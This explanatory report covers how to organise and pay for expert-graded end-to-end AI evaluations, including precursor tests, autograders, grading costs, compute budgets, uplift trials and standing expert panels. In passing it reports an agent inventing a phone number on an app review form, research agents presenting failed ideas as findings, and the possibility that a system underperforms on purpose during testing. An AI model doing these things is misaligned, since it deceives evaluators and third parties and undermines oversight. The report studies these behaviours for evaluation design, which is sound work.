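# How to organise and pay for routine AI evaluations graded by human experts

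## What expert-graded end-to-end evaluation is and why it is rarely routine

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do or how it tends to behave. The companies that build AI systems (developers) run evaluations before releasing a system. Safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced AI, and other outside organisations (external evaluators) also run them. Most evaluations consist of short tasks whose answers a program can check. But some abilities, such as running a research project or carrying out a cyberattack from start to finish, show only when a system attempts the whole job and an expert examines the result.

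An expert-graded end-to-end evaluation tests abilities of this kind directly. The AI does the whole task as a professional would, from the goal to the finished product. A grader qualified in the field then scores the work, usually against written criteria (a rubric).

### One ability, two tests

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports an evaluation of this kind on a harmless subject. The evaluation used the central questions of two machine-learning papers that were under submission to NeurIPS, a leading conference, and not yet public. Each question was given to an AI agent, meaning a language model with software (a scaffold) that lets it run code, browse the web and work over many steps. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage and credits for renting processors. It had to read the literature, form hypotheses, run experiments and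 write a paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

The agents did almost all the engineering alone. They debugged rented machines that kept crashing and ran hundreds of experiments, and the team had to patch only one software fault for them. But the graders rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, and criticised the agents' judgement. One agent had planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents dropped their boldest ideas after trying them on small, hand-picked or artificial data, and presented the failures as findings.

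*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) re-examined CORE-Bench, which tests one ingredient of the same ability. An agent receives the code and data behind a published paper, gets the code to run and answers questions about the output. A program then compares the answers with the known values. This is a precursor task, meaning one that is shorter, easily scored and aimed at one part of a larger ability. On the corrected set of 39 tasks, the best agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 100%, and the next four each scored 97.4%. The agents whose papers the graders rejected ran on its successor, Claude Opus 4.8, and could not produce acceptable research of their own even though the older model could reproduce other people's research almost without fault.

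Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders had also spent months on their own answers to the same questions, which may have made them stricter. But the rejections were clear, and a run on one of the questions with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed most of the same faults. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the evaluation with newer models, and the results could differ.

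### What a pass or a fail proves

The gap between the two tests matters most where safety is at stake. A developer often argues that its system is safe because it cannot do a given dangerous thing, even with every safeguard switched off, which is called an inability claim. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) noted that developers largely relied on such claims, explicitly or implicitly, and set out how to argue one for cyberattacks. The developer first specifies an attacker, a method and a target, such as an amateur who, with the system's help, could find flaws in critical infrastructure as well as a trained beginner. It then tests the system on proxy tasks that stand in for the real attack. The results apply to the real attack only if the proxy tasks represent it, and the template requires the developer to state that assumption and give evidence for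 it.

Suppose no system can do a dangerous task without being able to do a certain precursor task. Then a system that fails the precursor task cannot do the dangerous one, but a system that passes it may or may not be able to.

Failing a precursor test is therefore the best result a developer can hope for, and the cheapest. *Safety Cases* (2024), an early catalogue of arguments for the safety of AI systems, recommends testing components and easier versions of a dangerous task, because a system that fails the easier version is still a margin of safety away from the hard one. But Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that nobody can guarantee the precursor ability will appear first. It may appear together with the dangerous one, or so shortly before it that the next scheduled test comes too late.

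When a system passes a precursor test, evaluators can no longer use that test to argue that the system is safe, but the pass doesn't show that it is dangerous. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of testing by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives an example from biology. Systems had learned to retrieve the DNA sequences needed for a plasmid, a ring of DNA that laboratories use in genetic engineering, but they still struggled to design one from start to finish, for instance because they joined the pieces in the wrong order. Someone who had seen only the retrieval scores would have overestimated the systems' ability to design plasmids.

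Failure on the full task supports a claim of inability more directly than failure on a proxy, because it depends less on whether the proxy is a good one. It is still weaker evidence than it looks, because the fault may lie with the testers. Barnett and Thiergart cite a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws. With a better scaffold, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. Similarly, GPT-5.4 scored 51% on CORE-Bench in one scaffold and 95% in another. A system might also underperform on purpose. And if it passes every part but fails the whole, a single improvement could be enough for it to succeed. The two rejected papers therefore show only that particular agents did not produce publishable research on two questions in six days, not that the underlying models could not.

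Passing the full task shows that the system can do it, at least under the conditions of the test. One success may have been lucky, so it doesn't show how often the system would succeed. But even one success means the developer can no longer claim that the system is unable to do that task. The developer has to argue instead that safeguards will stop the system, or that the system would not do the task even though it could.

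Precursors support a claim of inability only while systems fail them, and systems are starting to pass them. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's acknowledgement, in its documentation for its model Mythos Preview, that the model had reached the ceiling of many of the company's objectively scored tests. A developer who still wants to claim inability then needs harder tasks, many of which people have to grade.

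### Writing the expert's judgement down once

AISI met the cost of human judgement early, in human uplift studies. A human uplift study is an experiment that measures how much an AI system improves people's performance at a task. One group works with the system and a control group works with the internet alone, on the same task and for the same time, sometimes for weeks. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, would add a third condition in which the system works alone, to see whether the person contributes anything. They express the result as a ratio:

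U = (performance of people with AI) ÷ (performance of people without AI)

A ratio of 1 means no uplift. If the unaided group cannot do the task at all, the ratio is infinite, which is treated as a warning that the system has given people an ability they lacked.

Such a study answers the question policymakers ask. In one AISI study, people without a scientific background who used advanced models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. But a large study can take months to plan, run and analyse. Vaccaro and colleagues tabulated nine public evaluations of AI on harmful tasks, most of them uplift experiments. Four give no sample size, one had eight participants per group, and only one released its data.

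AISI had run several uplift studies and found them too slow and expensive to repeat for every new model. *Long-Form Tasks* (Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink) describes the substitute it built. In a long-form task, a model has to write complete instructions for achieving a practical goal, which would take a human expert several hours. In the published example, the goal is a petunia that resists a pesticide and cannot pass the new gene to other plants through its pollen. Domain experts write the rubric, and a second language model, the autograder, applies it to every answer.

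The rubric has levels from 0 to 10, and each level includes all the requirements of the levels below. The autograder checks the levels in order, stops at the first requirement the answer fails, and reports the last level reached. A score below 5 means something essential is missing and the procedure would not work. Because one early omission can give an otherwise good answer a low score, the autograder also awards partial credits, from one to four points for each item on the list. It grades every answer ten times and reports the median. As a check, two human experts regrade five answers per task, chosen at random from those the autograder judged workable.

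On the petunia task, the autograder rated 86% of the answers from OpenAI's o1-preview as workable, but in that check the experts marked down more than 70% of the answers they reviewed across the models tested. Often the autograder had passed an answer that didn't name the exact piece of DNA that would carry the gene into the plant, even though the rubric required it. The experts had kept to the rubric, so the autograder had failed to apply written criteria rather than differed from them in opinion. The missing name might not have ruined the experiment, and Pencharz and colleagues themselves wonder whether the rubric was too strict. The check sampled only answers with passing scores, so it could show that the autograder was too lenient but not that it was too harsh.

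The method can apply the experts' criteria for success to any number of answers, but it misses whatever the experts did not foresee. A valid approach that is missing from the rubric scores low, and the autograder cannot check facts. The method also lacks a good reviewer's sense of which flaws matter most. In the research experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human graders later raised, but listed the fatal ones alongside trivial ones, and the agents treated them all as equally serious. Finally, a long-form task ends with a document, so it covers all of the planning but not the practical work, where experiments fail and people have to work out why. AISI has narrowed this gap by trying out selected protocols in a real laboratory.

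"Once" also needs qualifying, because the rubric and the grading prompt took several rounds of revision and little of that work carries over to a task in another field. The saving comes from reusing a task on many models, since each new task has to be built almost from scratch.

### How far automatic scoring can go

There are strong reasons besides cost to let programs do the grading. AISI has tested more than 30 advanced systems. Its chemistry and biology question sets hold over 280 open-ended questions each, and it normally repeats each task ten times per model. No group of experts could read all the answers. With automatic scoring, an evaluator can give a new model the same test within days and compare the result with last year's. Small expert-graded studies are poorly suited to such comparisons. Kapoor and colleagues, who advocate these studies, accept that two runs of one agent can differ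 more than two different agents do.

Experts are not a fixed standard either. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. In *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen report from AISI that human graders introduce errors and biases of their own, which are laborious to detect. Vaccaro and colleagues propose using regression to predict uplift from benchmark scores, so that evaluators could save human trials for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift crosses a threshold. This is a sensible way to ration experts, but fitting the regression requires many uplift studies, and nine small, inconsistent ones are not enough.

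Automatic scores can mislead when used alone. Kapoor and colleagues argue that a task precise enough to score by program is also precise enough to train for, so scores can rise faster than the ability they are meant to measure. Scores can also understate ability, such as when an agent fails because a website requires proof that it is human. CORE-Bench had faults that could make scores too high or too low. Nadgir and colleagues found that 15 of its original 45 tasks had errors, such as wrong reference answers, and that an agent could solve 20 by a shortcut, such as reading a result already in the files. They found these faults by inspecting the agents' logs, partly by hand, and only once agents had become good enough to expose them.

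Some faults do not affect the score. Kapoor and colleagues had an agent build a simple iPhone app and take it through Apple's review. Apple approved the app, and a program that checked for publication would have recorded a success. But according to the logs, the agent had invented a phone number for the review form.

Expert and automated grading can be combined. When AISI tests a model that is markedly stronger than earlier ones, or from an unfamiliar family, experts typically grade 50 of its answers per question set. AISI compares their grades with the autograder's before relying on the autograder for the remaining answers. This works for answers of a few hundred words, but a week-long project gives graders much more to read and far fewer results to sample from.

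### What a routine would need

An evaluation is routine if evaluators repeat it for each major system on a schedule known in advance. Even a careful one-off study covers only the models available at the time. Most expert-graded end-to-end work so far has been one-off, and Kapoor and colleagues found that almost every published example lacked at least one basic element, such as public logs or a record of when humans stepped in. With their own project, CRUX, they aim to run evaluations regularly, and the iPhone app was the first.

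A routine programme needs five things, and different arrangements supply them.

| Need | Why it runs short | Arrangements that supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified graders | Few people know a given question well, and one careful review can take days | Standing expert panels; contracted evaluators and their networks of paid experts |
| Suitable tasks | A task loses its value once the answer is public, and each new one needs a new rubric | Secure task libraries that several evaluators share |
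| Access to the system | Developers decide who may test which version | Guaranteed access periods; embedded evaluators, whose staff work inside the developer |
| Time | Long tasks run for days, and grading starts only afterwards | Access periods of sufficient length; standing panels, which save the time of recruiting |
| Money | Expert hours and computing recur with every new system | Payment by developers or donors; levies (compulsory charges on a class of companies); pooled funds, which several developers fill and a separate administrator spends |

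Having plenty of one resource rarely makes up for lacking another. Kirgis and colleagues had willing graders, fresh questions and more budget than their agents used, but they could not test Anthropic's strongest model. Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in AI research, and they had no access to a version without the limits. One of their two questions can also no longer be used, because the original paper has since come out and any future agent with a web browser can look up the answer.

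## What one evaluation costs in expert hours, money and computing

An expert-graded evaluation has six steps. Evaluators write the tasks and the grading criteria, run the system on each task, remove anything that identifies who did the work, have several experts grade it separately, settle the graders' disagreements and report the result. They repeat all but the first step for every new system.

### From the task to the report

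Two benchmarks of ordinary professional work show what the steps involve. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) tested seven models from OpenAI and its competitors on tasks that lawyers, nurses, engineers and other professionals had drawn from their own jobs. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) gave AI agents 240 complete freelance projects, such as 3D models, videos and architectural plans. Both needed people to judge whether the work was good, although neither concerns dangerous abilities.

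For GDPval, OpenAI accepted fewer than one in ten of the professionals who applied to write tasks, and every task went through at least three human reviews. Mazeika and colleagues mostly bought finished projects from freelancers, at an average of $41 each, and discarded more than half of the 550 they collected.

The two teams also chose different grading criteria. GDPval's graders ranked an AI's work against a professional's without being told which was which. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. They switched to the single question of whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as the commissioned work. Expert-written rubrics fit better where the right result is known in advance, as in PaperBench, a 2025 test of whether AI can replicate AI research.

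OpenAI removed model names from the files, but graders could still guess which model had produced the work. OpenAI's own models used many em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. OpenAI left these clues in because changing the style would have changed the work under review.

Mazeika and colleagues settled disagreements on the Remote Labor Index by taking the majority verdict of three graders. They then re-examined every piece of AI work that the graders had passed, which was feasible because so few pieces passed. When comparing two AIs, they asked two graders first and called in a third only to break a tie.

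For the last step, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities. Under this standard, evaluators should describe their graders, the grading process and how far the graders agreed. If a model did the grading, they should state whether anyone compared its grades with people's. If such details could help an attacker, the developer should instead show them to an independent body, such as a safety institute, and publish that body's statement.

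### The grading bill

The cost of grading follows from a simple formula:

Grading cost = tasks × runs per task × graders per submission × hours per grading × hourly rate, plus adjudication

A submission is the work that one run produces, and adjudication is the extra expert time spent on settling disagreements. As an illustration, take an evaluation with 20 tasks, five runs of each, three graders per submission and four hours per grading:

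20 × 5 × 3 × 4 = 1,200 hours

Adding 10% for adjudication brings the total to 1,320 hours. At $150 an hour, those hours cost $198,000, or $1,980 per submission, excluding task writing, computing and security.

Because the inputs are multiplied, doubling any of them doubles the total. In practice, the inputs that vary most widely affect the total most. Each row of the table below changes one input and leaves the others as in the example.

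| Input | Low value | Total | High value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks (20) | 2 | $19,800 | 220 | $2,178,000 |
| Hours per grading (4) | 0.19 | $9,405 | 16 | $792,000 |
| Runs per task (5) | 1 | $39,600 | 10 | $396,000 |
| Hourly rate ($150) | $47 | $62,040 | $300 | $396,000 |
| Graders per submission (3) | 1 (nothing to adjudicate) | $60,000 | 5 | $330,000 |

The number of tasks has the widest range, but evaluators can choose it to fit their budget. They have much less control over the hours per grading, which depend on the work being graded and can change the total by a factor of more than 80. The low value, 0.19 hours, is the average on the Remote Labor Index. The high value assumes two working days for each review.

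Cutting runs weakens the result. If a system succeeds at a task one time in five, five runs have a 67% chance of showing at least one success, while a single run has a 20% chance. This loss is serious when the evaluation is meant to support a claim that the system cannot do the task, because one success is enough to disprove it.

### What graders' time has cost in practice

GDPval is closer to the example than any short-answer test is. In OpenAI's published results, each model attempted 220 tasks three times and three people graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 gradings per model. Each grading took over an hour on average, and 109 minutes when the grader was new to the question. Grading one model therefore took roughly 2,000 to 3,600 expert hours.

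Patwardhan and colleagues put the cost of a 109-minute review at $86, or about $47 an hour. At that rate, grading one model would cost roughly $94,000 to $170,000. These totals come from multiplying the published averages and are not spending that OpenAI reported. They are probably too low, because the $86 is based on median wages for each occupation and OpenAI recruited unusually experienced people.

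Freelance rates are lower still. The professionals behind the Remote Labor Index charged an average of $633 for projects that took an average of 29 hours, or about $22 an hour. Neither figure is the rate for a virologist or a specialist in attacks on industrial control systems. The example assumes $150 an hour, about three times the GDPval wage, and an evaluator should replace that assumption with actual quotes.

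On the Remote Labor Index, graders needed only 11.4 minutes per project, although the projects had taken days. With three graders per project, grading one agent's results took about 137 hours. Grading took so little time because most of the work was bad. Graders were told to stop as soon as they found a flaw that made the work unusable, and they often found one quickly, such as a corrupted file or an eight-second video where the client had asked for eight minutes.

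Mazeika and colleagues expected grading to take longer as the agents' work improved, and it has improved quickly. At the benchmark's release, the best agent completed 2.5% of projects to a professional standard. Less than a year later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5. An evaluator who relies on last year's grading times will therefore budget too little, because graders have to read a good submission to the end.

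Newer evaluations have the same problem. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI on work that their research organisation, Epoch AI, does regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. The best two models met 65% of the rubric on average. Epoch judged the work by the standards it applies to its own staff, and found this more laborious than running most standard benchmarks.

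### Why one grader is not enough

Experts often disagree about the same work. On GDPval, agreement between two graders averaged 71%. A pair of grades counts as full agreement when both graders prefer the same piece of work, half agreement when one of them calls it a tie, and no agreement when they prefer opposite pieces. Two graders choosing at random without ties would average 50%, so the experts' agreement was only about two-fifths of the way from chance to perfect.

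The Remote Labor Index reports much higher agreement between graders, 94.4%, but two graders who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would still agree about 95% of the time, because they would both fail nearly everything. Its comparisons between two AIs are more informative. Graders chose among three answers and agreed 56.9% of the time, against 33% by chance, and they gave opposite verdicts in only 5.9% of cases.

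Averaging several grades reduces the effect of one person's mistakes. Reliability, in the statistical sense, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between submissions and not from the graders. The Spearman-Brown formula, which comes from psychological testing, gives the reliability of an average:

R = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of one grader and k is the number of graders. If r is 0.5, half of the variation is real and half is error. Averaging three graders leaves the real half unchanged and cuts the error to a third of its size, so the reliability rises to 0.75:

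R = 3 × 0.5 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 0.75

Each additional grader improves reliability by less than the one before. The second raises it from 0.5 to 0.67, the third to 0.75, the fourth to 0.80 and the fifth to 0.83. In the illustrative evaluation, every grader after the third costs another $66,000. It may be cheaper to improve the individual grader, because one grader with a reliability of 0.75 is as reliable as three with 0.5. Mazeika and colleagues did this by revising their instructions and checking graders' work until agreement reached at least 85% on a random subset of projects. The final version brought agreement to 94.4%.

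If each submission needs only a pass or a fail, the tie-breaking method also saves money. If two graders disagree on 30% of submissions and a third decides those, the example takes 920 hours instead of 1,320 and costs $138,000. But when the first two graders agree on a wrong verdict, no third grader reviews it.

The formula assumes that graders make mistakes independently. If half of their error is shared, for example because they all like confident prose, they will agree more, and an evaluator who estimates reliability from their agreement will get 0.75 for one grader and 0.90 for three. But only 0.60 of the variation in the three-grader average reflects real quality, and adding more graders could never raise that share above 0.67. High agreement is therefore weak evidence of accuracy when graders have the same training, the same blind spots or the same guess about which submissions came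 from an AI.

Averaging also can't supply knowledge that no grader has. In one Remote Labor Index project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator. The 3D model that should have produced the picture was crude and malformed. A grader who can't use 3D software might never notice, and three such graders might all miss it too. Catching the fault takes a better-qualified grader or a physical test of the result, and both cost more than adding another grader with the same skills.

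### How much computing to buy

Evaluators also need to set a budget for each run, usually in tokens, which are the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes. If the budget is too small, the system may fail a task it could have finished.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests in which AISI and Irregular, a security company, gave models far larger token budgets than are usual in cyber evaluations. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further gain cost twice as much as the one before. The runs still cost only about $10 on average and less than $60 at most.

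AISI later tried larger token budgets on seven benchmarks. The Decoder reports in *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* that success on software tasks rose by about 25% when the budget grew from one million to ten million tokens. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, models stopped improving within the standard budget. AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code. Agents can't do this on many expert-graded tasks, so the cyber results may overstate how much a larger budget would help on them.

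AISI found that an agent uses millions of tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, and billions on a task that takes a person a week. A cyber run could have cost at most $60 for 50 million tokens. At that rate, a billion tokens would cost $1,200.

The 100 runs of the illustrative evaluation could therefore cost very different amounts:

- At the average price of AISI's cyber runs, they would cost $1,000.
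- At the Remote Labor Index's current spending limits of $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, they would cost at most $5,000 to $15,000.
- At the $3,000 of model usage that each agent could spend in the NeurIPS experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, they would cost up to $300,000, which is more than the grading.

Saving on computing makes little sense for tasks of a few hours. Grading one submission costs $1,980 in the example, and an evaluator who cuts $50 of computing from a run may end up paying three experts to grade unfinished work.

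AISI now tests models at several computing budgets and treats a result as meaningful only once more computing no longer extends what the model can do. Extra budget levels are almost free with automatic scoring, but each one needs another full round of expert grading, so three levels would bring the example to $594,000. It would be cheaper to find the level at which scores flatten on similar tasks that a program can score, and then have experts grade only the runs at that level. This works only if the two kinds of task respond to computing in the same way, and the HealthBench result is a reason to check that first.

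### A randomised trial in a real laboratory

Evaluations cost much more when people have to physically carry out the task. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the largest public trial of this kind, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models with their safety classifiers switched off. The participants worked on five laboratory tasks that together model how a virus is made from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. They received training only in safety and the general use of AI.

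The main outcome was completion of three core tasks, which 5.2% of the AI group (4 of 77) and 6.6% of the internet group (5 of 76) achieved. That difference could easily be due to chance. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), and its members tended to get further through the steps of each task.

The trial ran for eight weeks, with 39 four-hour sessions. Participants attended 37 sessions on average, or about 22,600 hours in total, and the organisers paid them by the hour. At an assumed $20 an hour, their wages would come to about $450,000, more than twice the grading bill in the illustrative evaluation. Laboratory space, materials and staff would cost extra.

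The staffing was also demanding. Two coordinators carried samples from the participants to the assessors, and were the only study staff who knew each participant's group. An independent statistician randomised the participants, and a separate committee of three decided who had attended enough sessions to be included in a secondary analysis. Expert graders played a small part because instruments could measure most of the results, for example by counting living cells or sequencing DNA. Using instruments avoids disagreement between graders, but it saves little compared with the cost of producing the samples.

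Even so, the trial's main result was imprecise. The team had chosen the number of participants expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed. So few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, such as a fivefold uplift, because missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. The trial did better by that standard, since the range of plausible effects on the main outcome ended at 2.6 times. It provides fair evidence against a very large uplift from those models, but little evidence about a moderate one.

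The models were also no longer new when the results came out. Participants began in June 2025 with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and received GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. When the paper appeared on 18 February 2026, the newest of these models was about six months old, and those available from the start were about eight months old or older.

Despite its cost, the trial did not cover the whole job. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did the tasks separately rather than as one project. An end-to-end test would take longer and probably need more participants, because even fewer would finish.

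### Letting a model grade first

The most obvious way to cut the cost is to have a language model grade everything and experts check a sample. OpenAI built a model grader for GDPval that agreed with the experts 66% of the time, only five points less than the experts agreed with each other. Random guessing would agree 50% of the time, so the grader beat chance by 16 points, about three-quarters of the experts' 21.

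The grader, which is based on GPT-5, agreed with the experts less than that average when it judged strong OpenAI models. This fits other evidence that models favor their own answers. The grader also could not reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, for instance because they needed internet access. OpenAI still recommends expert grading.

The Center for AI Safety ran a harder test on the Remote Labor Index. It built a judge from an advanced AI agent that opened each file in the proper software and decided whether a client would accept the work. The team adjusted the judge until its pass rate on four earlier models matched the human rate of 3.3%, then tried it on two models not used in the adjustment. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, compared with 6.3% for human graders, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%.

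The judge still ranked the models nearly correctly, so an evaluator who only wants to know which of two systems is better could use it, at least when the gap is large. But deciding whether a system can do a dangerous task at all requires the absolute rate, which the judge got wrong by a factor of two to three.

The team's explanation is that judging this work requires the same skills as doing it. An agent that struggles with 3D software won't build a proper model and won't notice when another agent hasn't. A second cause may be that, in the new runs, a critic agent reviewed each piece of work and sent it back until the critic approved it or the money ran out. An AI judge may well approve work that an AI critic has already approved, whatever a client would think.

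If a judge passes too much work but rarely fails good work, experts can correct its results by grading only the projects it passes. For Opus 4.8, they would have had to grade 45 projects instead of 240.

The risk is that the judge fails work that should have passed, which makes a system look safer than it is. Suppose the judge passes 20 of the 100 submissions in the illustrative evaluation, and experts grade those 20 and a random 20 of the other 80. The bill falls from $198,000 to $79,200. But even if the experts find no mistakes among the 20 failed submissions they grade, the judge could still have missed as many as nine successes among the 80, at the usual 95% confidence level. To be equally confident that it missed no more than two, the experts would have to grade 50 of the 80 and find no mistakes. They would then be grading 70 submissions in all, which saves only 30%.

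Sampling saves far more when there are many short answers: the 50 that AISI's experts typically check stand for about 2,800.

The sample also has to come from the system under test. The Remote Labor Index judge matched the human pass rate almost exactly on the four earlier models because the team had tuned it on them, so evaluators who checked only those models' work would have had no warning of what happened with the next generation. Every new system therefore requires some expert hours. Evaluators need most of those hours for systems much stronger than earlier ones, where an AI judge's grades are least reliable and a claim that the system can't do something is most in doubt.

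## Standing expert panels at public institutes

Every new system needs some expert grading, and an institute that recruits graders from scratch each time loses weeks before grading starts. It could remove that delay by keeping a standing panel of outside experts, already vetted, trained and under contract, and calling on them whenever a system arrives. The public bodies that test AI have much of what this requires, including staff, computing and sometimes access to unreleased systems, but none has announced a panel that regularly grades long tasks.

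### How a panel would work

The institute would recruit by field, and the fields have to be narrow because a chemist who can judge a synthesis route can't necessarily judge an experiment with living cells. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) similarly proposes approving each independent verification organisation (IVO) only for defined kinds of work. IVOs are the licensed outside evaluators that several US laws and bills provide for. Much of the paper's advice on choosing and checking people would also suit a panel.

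Candidates then need security clearance if they will read work that could help an attacker, and clearance can take months. They also declare their ties to developers, such as jobs, consultancies, research grants and shares. Kalkar and colleagues support a rule that people should recuse themselves from evaluating a company if they or their immediate family directly hold shares in it.

New members train on sample submissions that experienced graders have already scored. They grade the samples alone, compare their scores with the agreed ones, discuss the differences and repeat until their scores are close enough. The institute can pay members by the hour, pay them a retainer for staying available, or do both.

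When a system arrives, a coordinator removes its name from the submissions, excludes members with ties to the developer and draws graders at random from the rest, so that nobody can pick a lenient one. The coordinator also mixes in a few submissions whose correct grade the institute has already established, without telling the graders which they are. Members who get too many of these wrong go back to training or leave the panel.

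Members serve fixed terms and then leave the panel, which brings in new views and keeps a small group from setting the standard permanently. With three-year terms, the institute has to recruit, clear and train a third of the panel every year.

### What public institutes have now

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It tests leading systems before and after release and informs the government about them, but it cannot force a developer to do anything. AISI gives its funding as £66 million per financial year. In the plan DSIT (2025) published in October 2025, that figure applies only to 2025/26. AISI then receives £60 million a year until 2029/30, or £240 million over four years, "to maintain current operations". A Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint, an Indian newspaper, mentions the £240 million alongside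 the annual £66 million, which makes them look like separate sums.

The government promised more funding in October 2026, in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* and techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) both report that AISI's share is an additional £120 million, but neither gives the years it covers. If spread evenly over the three years from 2027/28, it would raise AISI's budget to £100 million a year.

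AISI has over 100 technical staff, according to DSIT's annual report for 2025 to 2026. They build tests, run models and research safeguards and control. AISI also has experts grade samples of answers, and it works with outside companies. Its description of itself covers its staff, advisory board, grants and collaborations, but does not mention a standing list of graders.

Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Mint's columnist puts its budget at $10 million a year, which is not an official figure. CAISI can draw on other agencies. In November 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute, it set up a taskforce with specialists from the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the National Institutes of Health. Many such specialists already hold security clearances, so they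 are the nearest thing the US has to a vetted pool of graders. But they have other jobs, and CAISI does not control their time.

A discussion draft in Congress, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, would also make CAISI the main licensing body for IVOs that assess the most advanced models. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a licensing body should not carry out evaluations, because the two roles conflict. Under the draft, CAISI would have to either stop testing or license organisations that do the same work as its own staff.

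The EU's AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts. Under the European Commission's 2025 rules, the panel can have up to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. The Commission selects them for their expertise in AI and their independence from AI companies, and they must publish their interests. The panel advises the AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, and can alert it to serious risks. The Commission can also appoint members to evaluate a model on its behalf. National authorities can ask for the experts' help too, and the Act allows the EU to charge the authorities for it.

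The panel would still be a poor source of graders. Its sixty members have to cover every kind of risk, and the law requires expertise in AI, which a good virologist may not have. Members ordinarily give advice. The Commission may ask them to evaluate a model, but the law doesn't make grading a regular duty.

New York's centre began as a research project. In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul announced a Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, part of the State University of New York (SUNY). Its initial funding was $30 million from donors led by Tom Secunda, a co-founder of Bloomberg LP, and $25 million from the state (SUNY, 2026). EIN Presswire's fuller copy of the press release, *Independent AI Research Center Coming to SUNY Binghamton*, describes the $25 million as capital investment, which normally pays for buildings and equipment rather than experts' time.

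In November Hochul gave the centre the job of testing advanced AI systems. More than 80 scientists from across the state will examine whether the systems are secure, whether people can manipulate them and whether they compromise privacy, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*. They will use the computers of Empire AI, a consortium with about $340 million of public money and $160 million of private money, according to ABC Color's *Nueva York crea el primer centro estatal de EE.UU* (2026).

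The centre's 80 academics, who have separate specialities, look more like a panel than AISI's staff does. But Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* points out that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly. Its members could grade the work of a released system, but only after the developer has decided to release it.

### Idle graders or long queues

Developers often release competing systems within days of each other. A panel large enough to grade them all promptly has little to do in other weeks, while a smaller panel stays busy but delays some evaluations.

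Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a rough idea of the exchange. If systems arrive at random and each needs the same amount of grading, then:

Average wait = T × u ÷ (2 × (1 − u))

When the panel spends 50% of its working time grading, the average wait is half the time the panel needs to grade one system. At 90%, the average wait is four and a half times the grading time.

The illustrative evaluation in the previous section needed 1,320 expert hours per system, at $150 an hour. Suppose 12 systems arrive each year, which is close to AISI's pace of more than 30 models in about three years, and each panel member can give 20 hours a month. A panel of 66 could supply exactly the hours required, but it would fall further and further behind because it can't carry unused hours from quiet months into busy ones. The table shows three larger panels. In the first cost column, the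 institute pays members for all 20 hours whether or not there is work. In the second, it pays for the hours they work, plus a retainer worth 10% of the hours they keep free.

| Members | Time spent grading | Grading time per system | Average wait | Yearly cost, all hours paid | Yearly cost with 10% retainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88 | 75% | 23 days | 34 days | $3.17 million | $2.69 million |
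| 132 | 50% | 15 days | 8 days | $4.75 million | $2.85 million |
| 198 | 33% | 10 days | 3 days | $7.13 million | $3.09 million |

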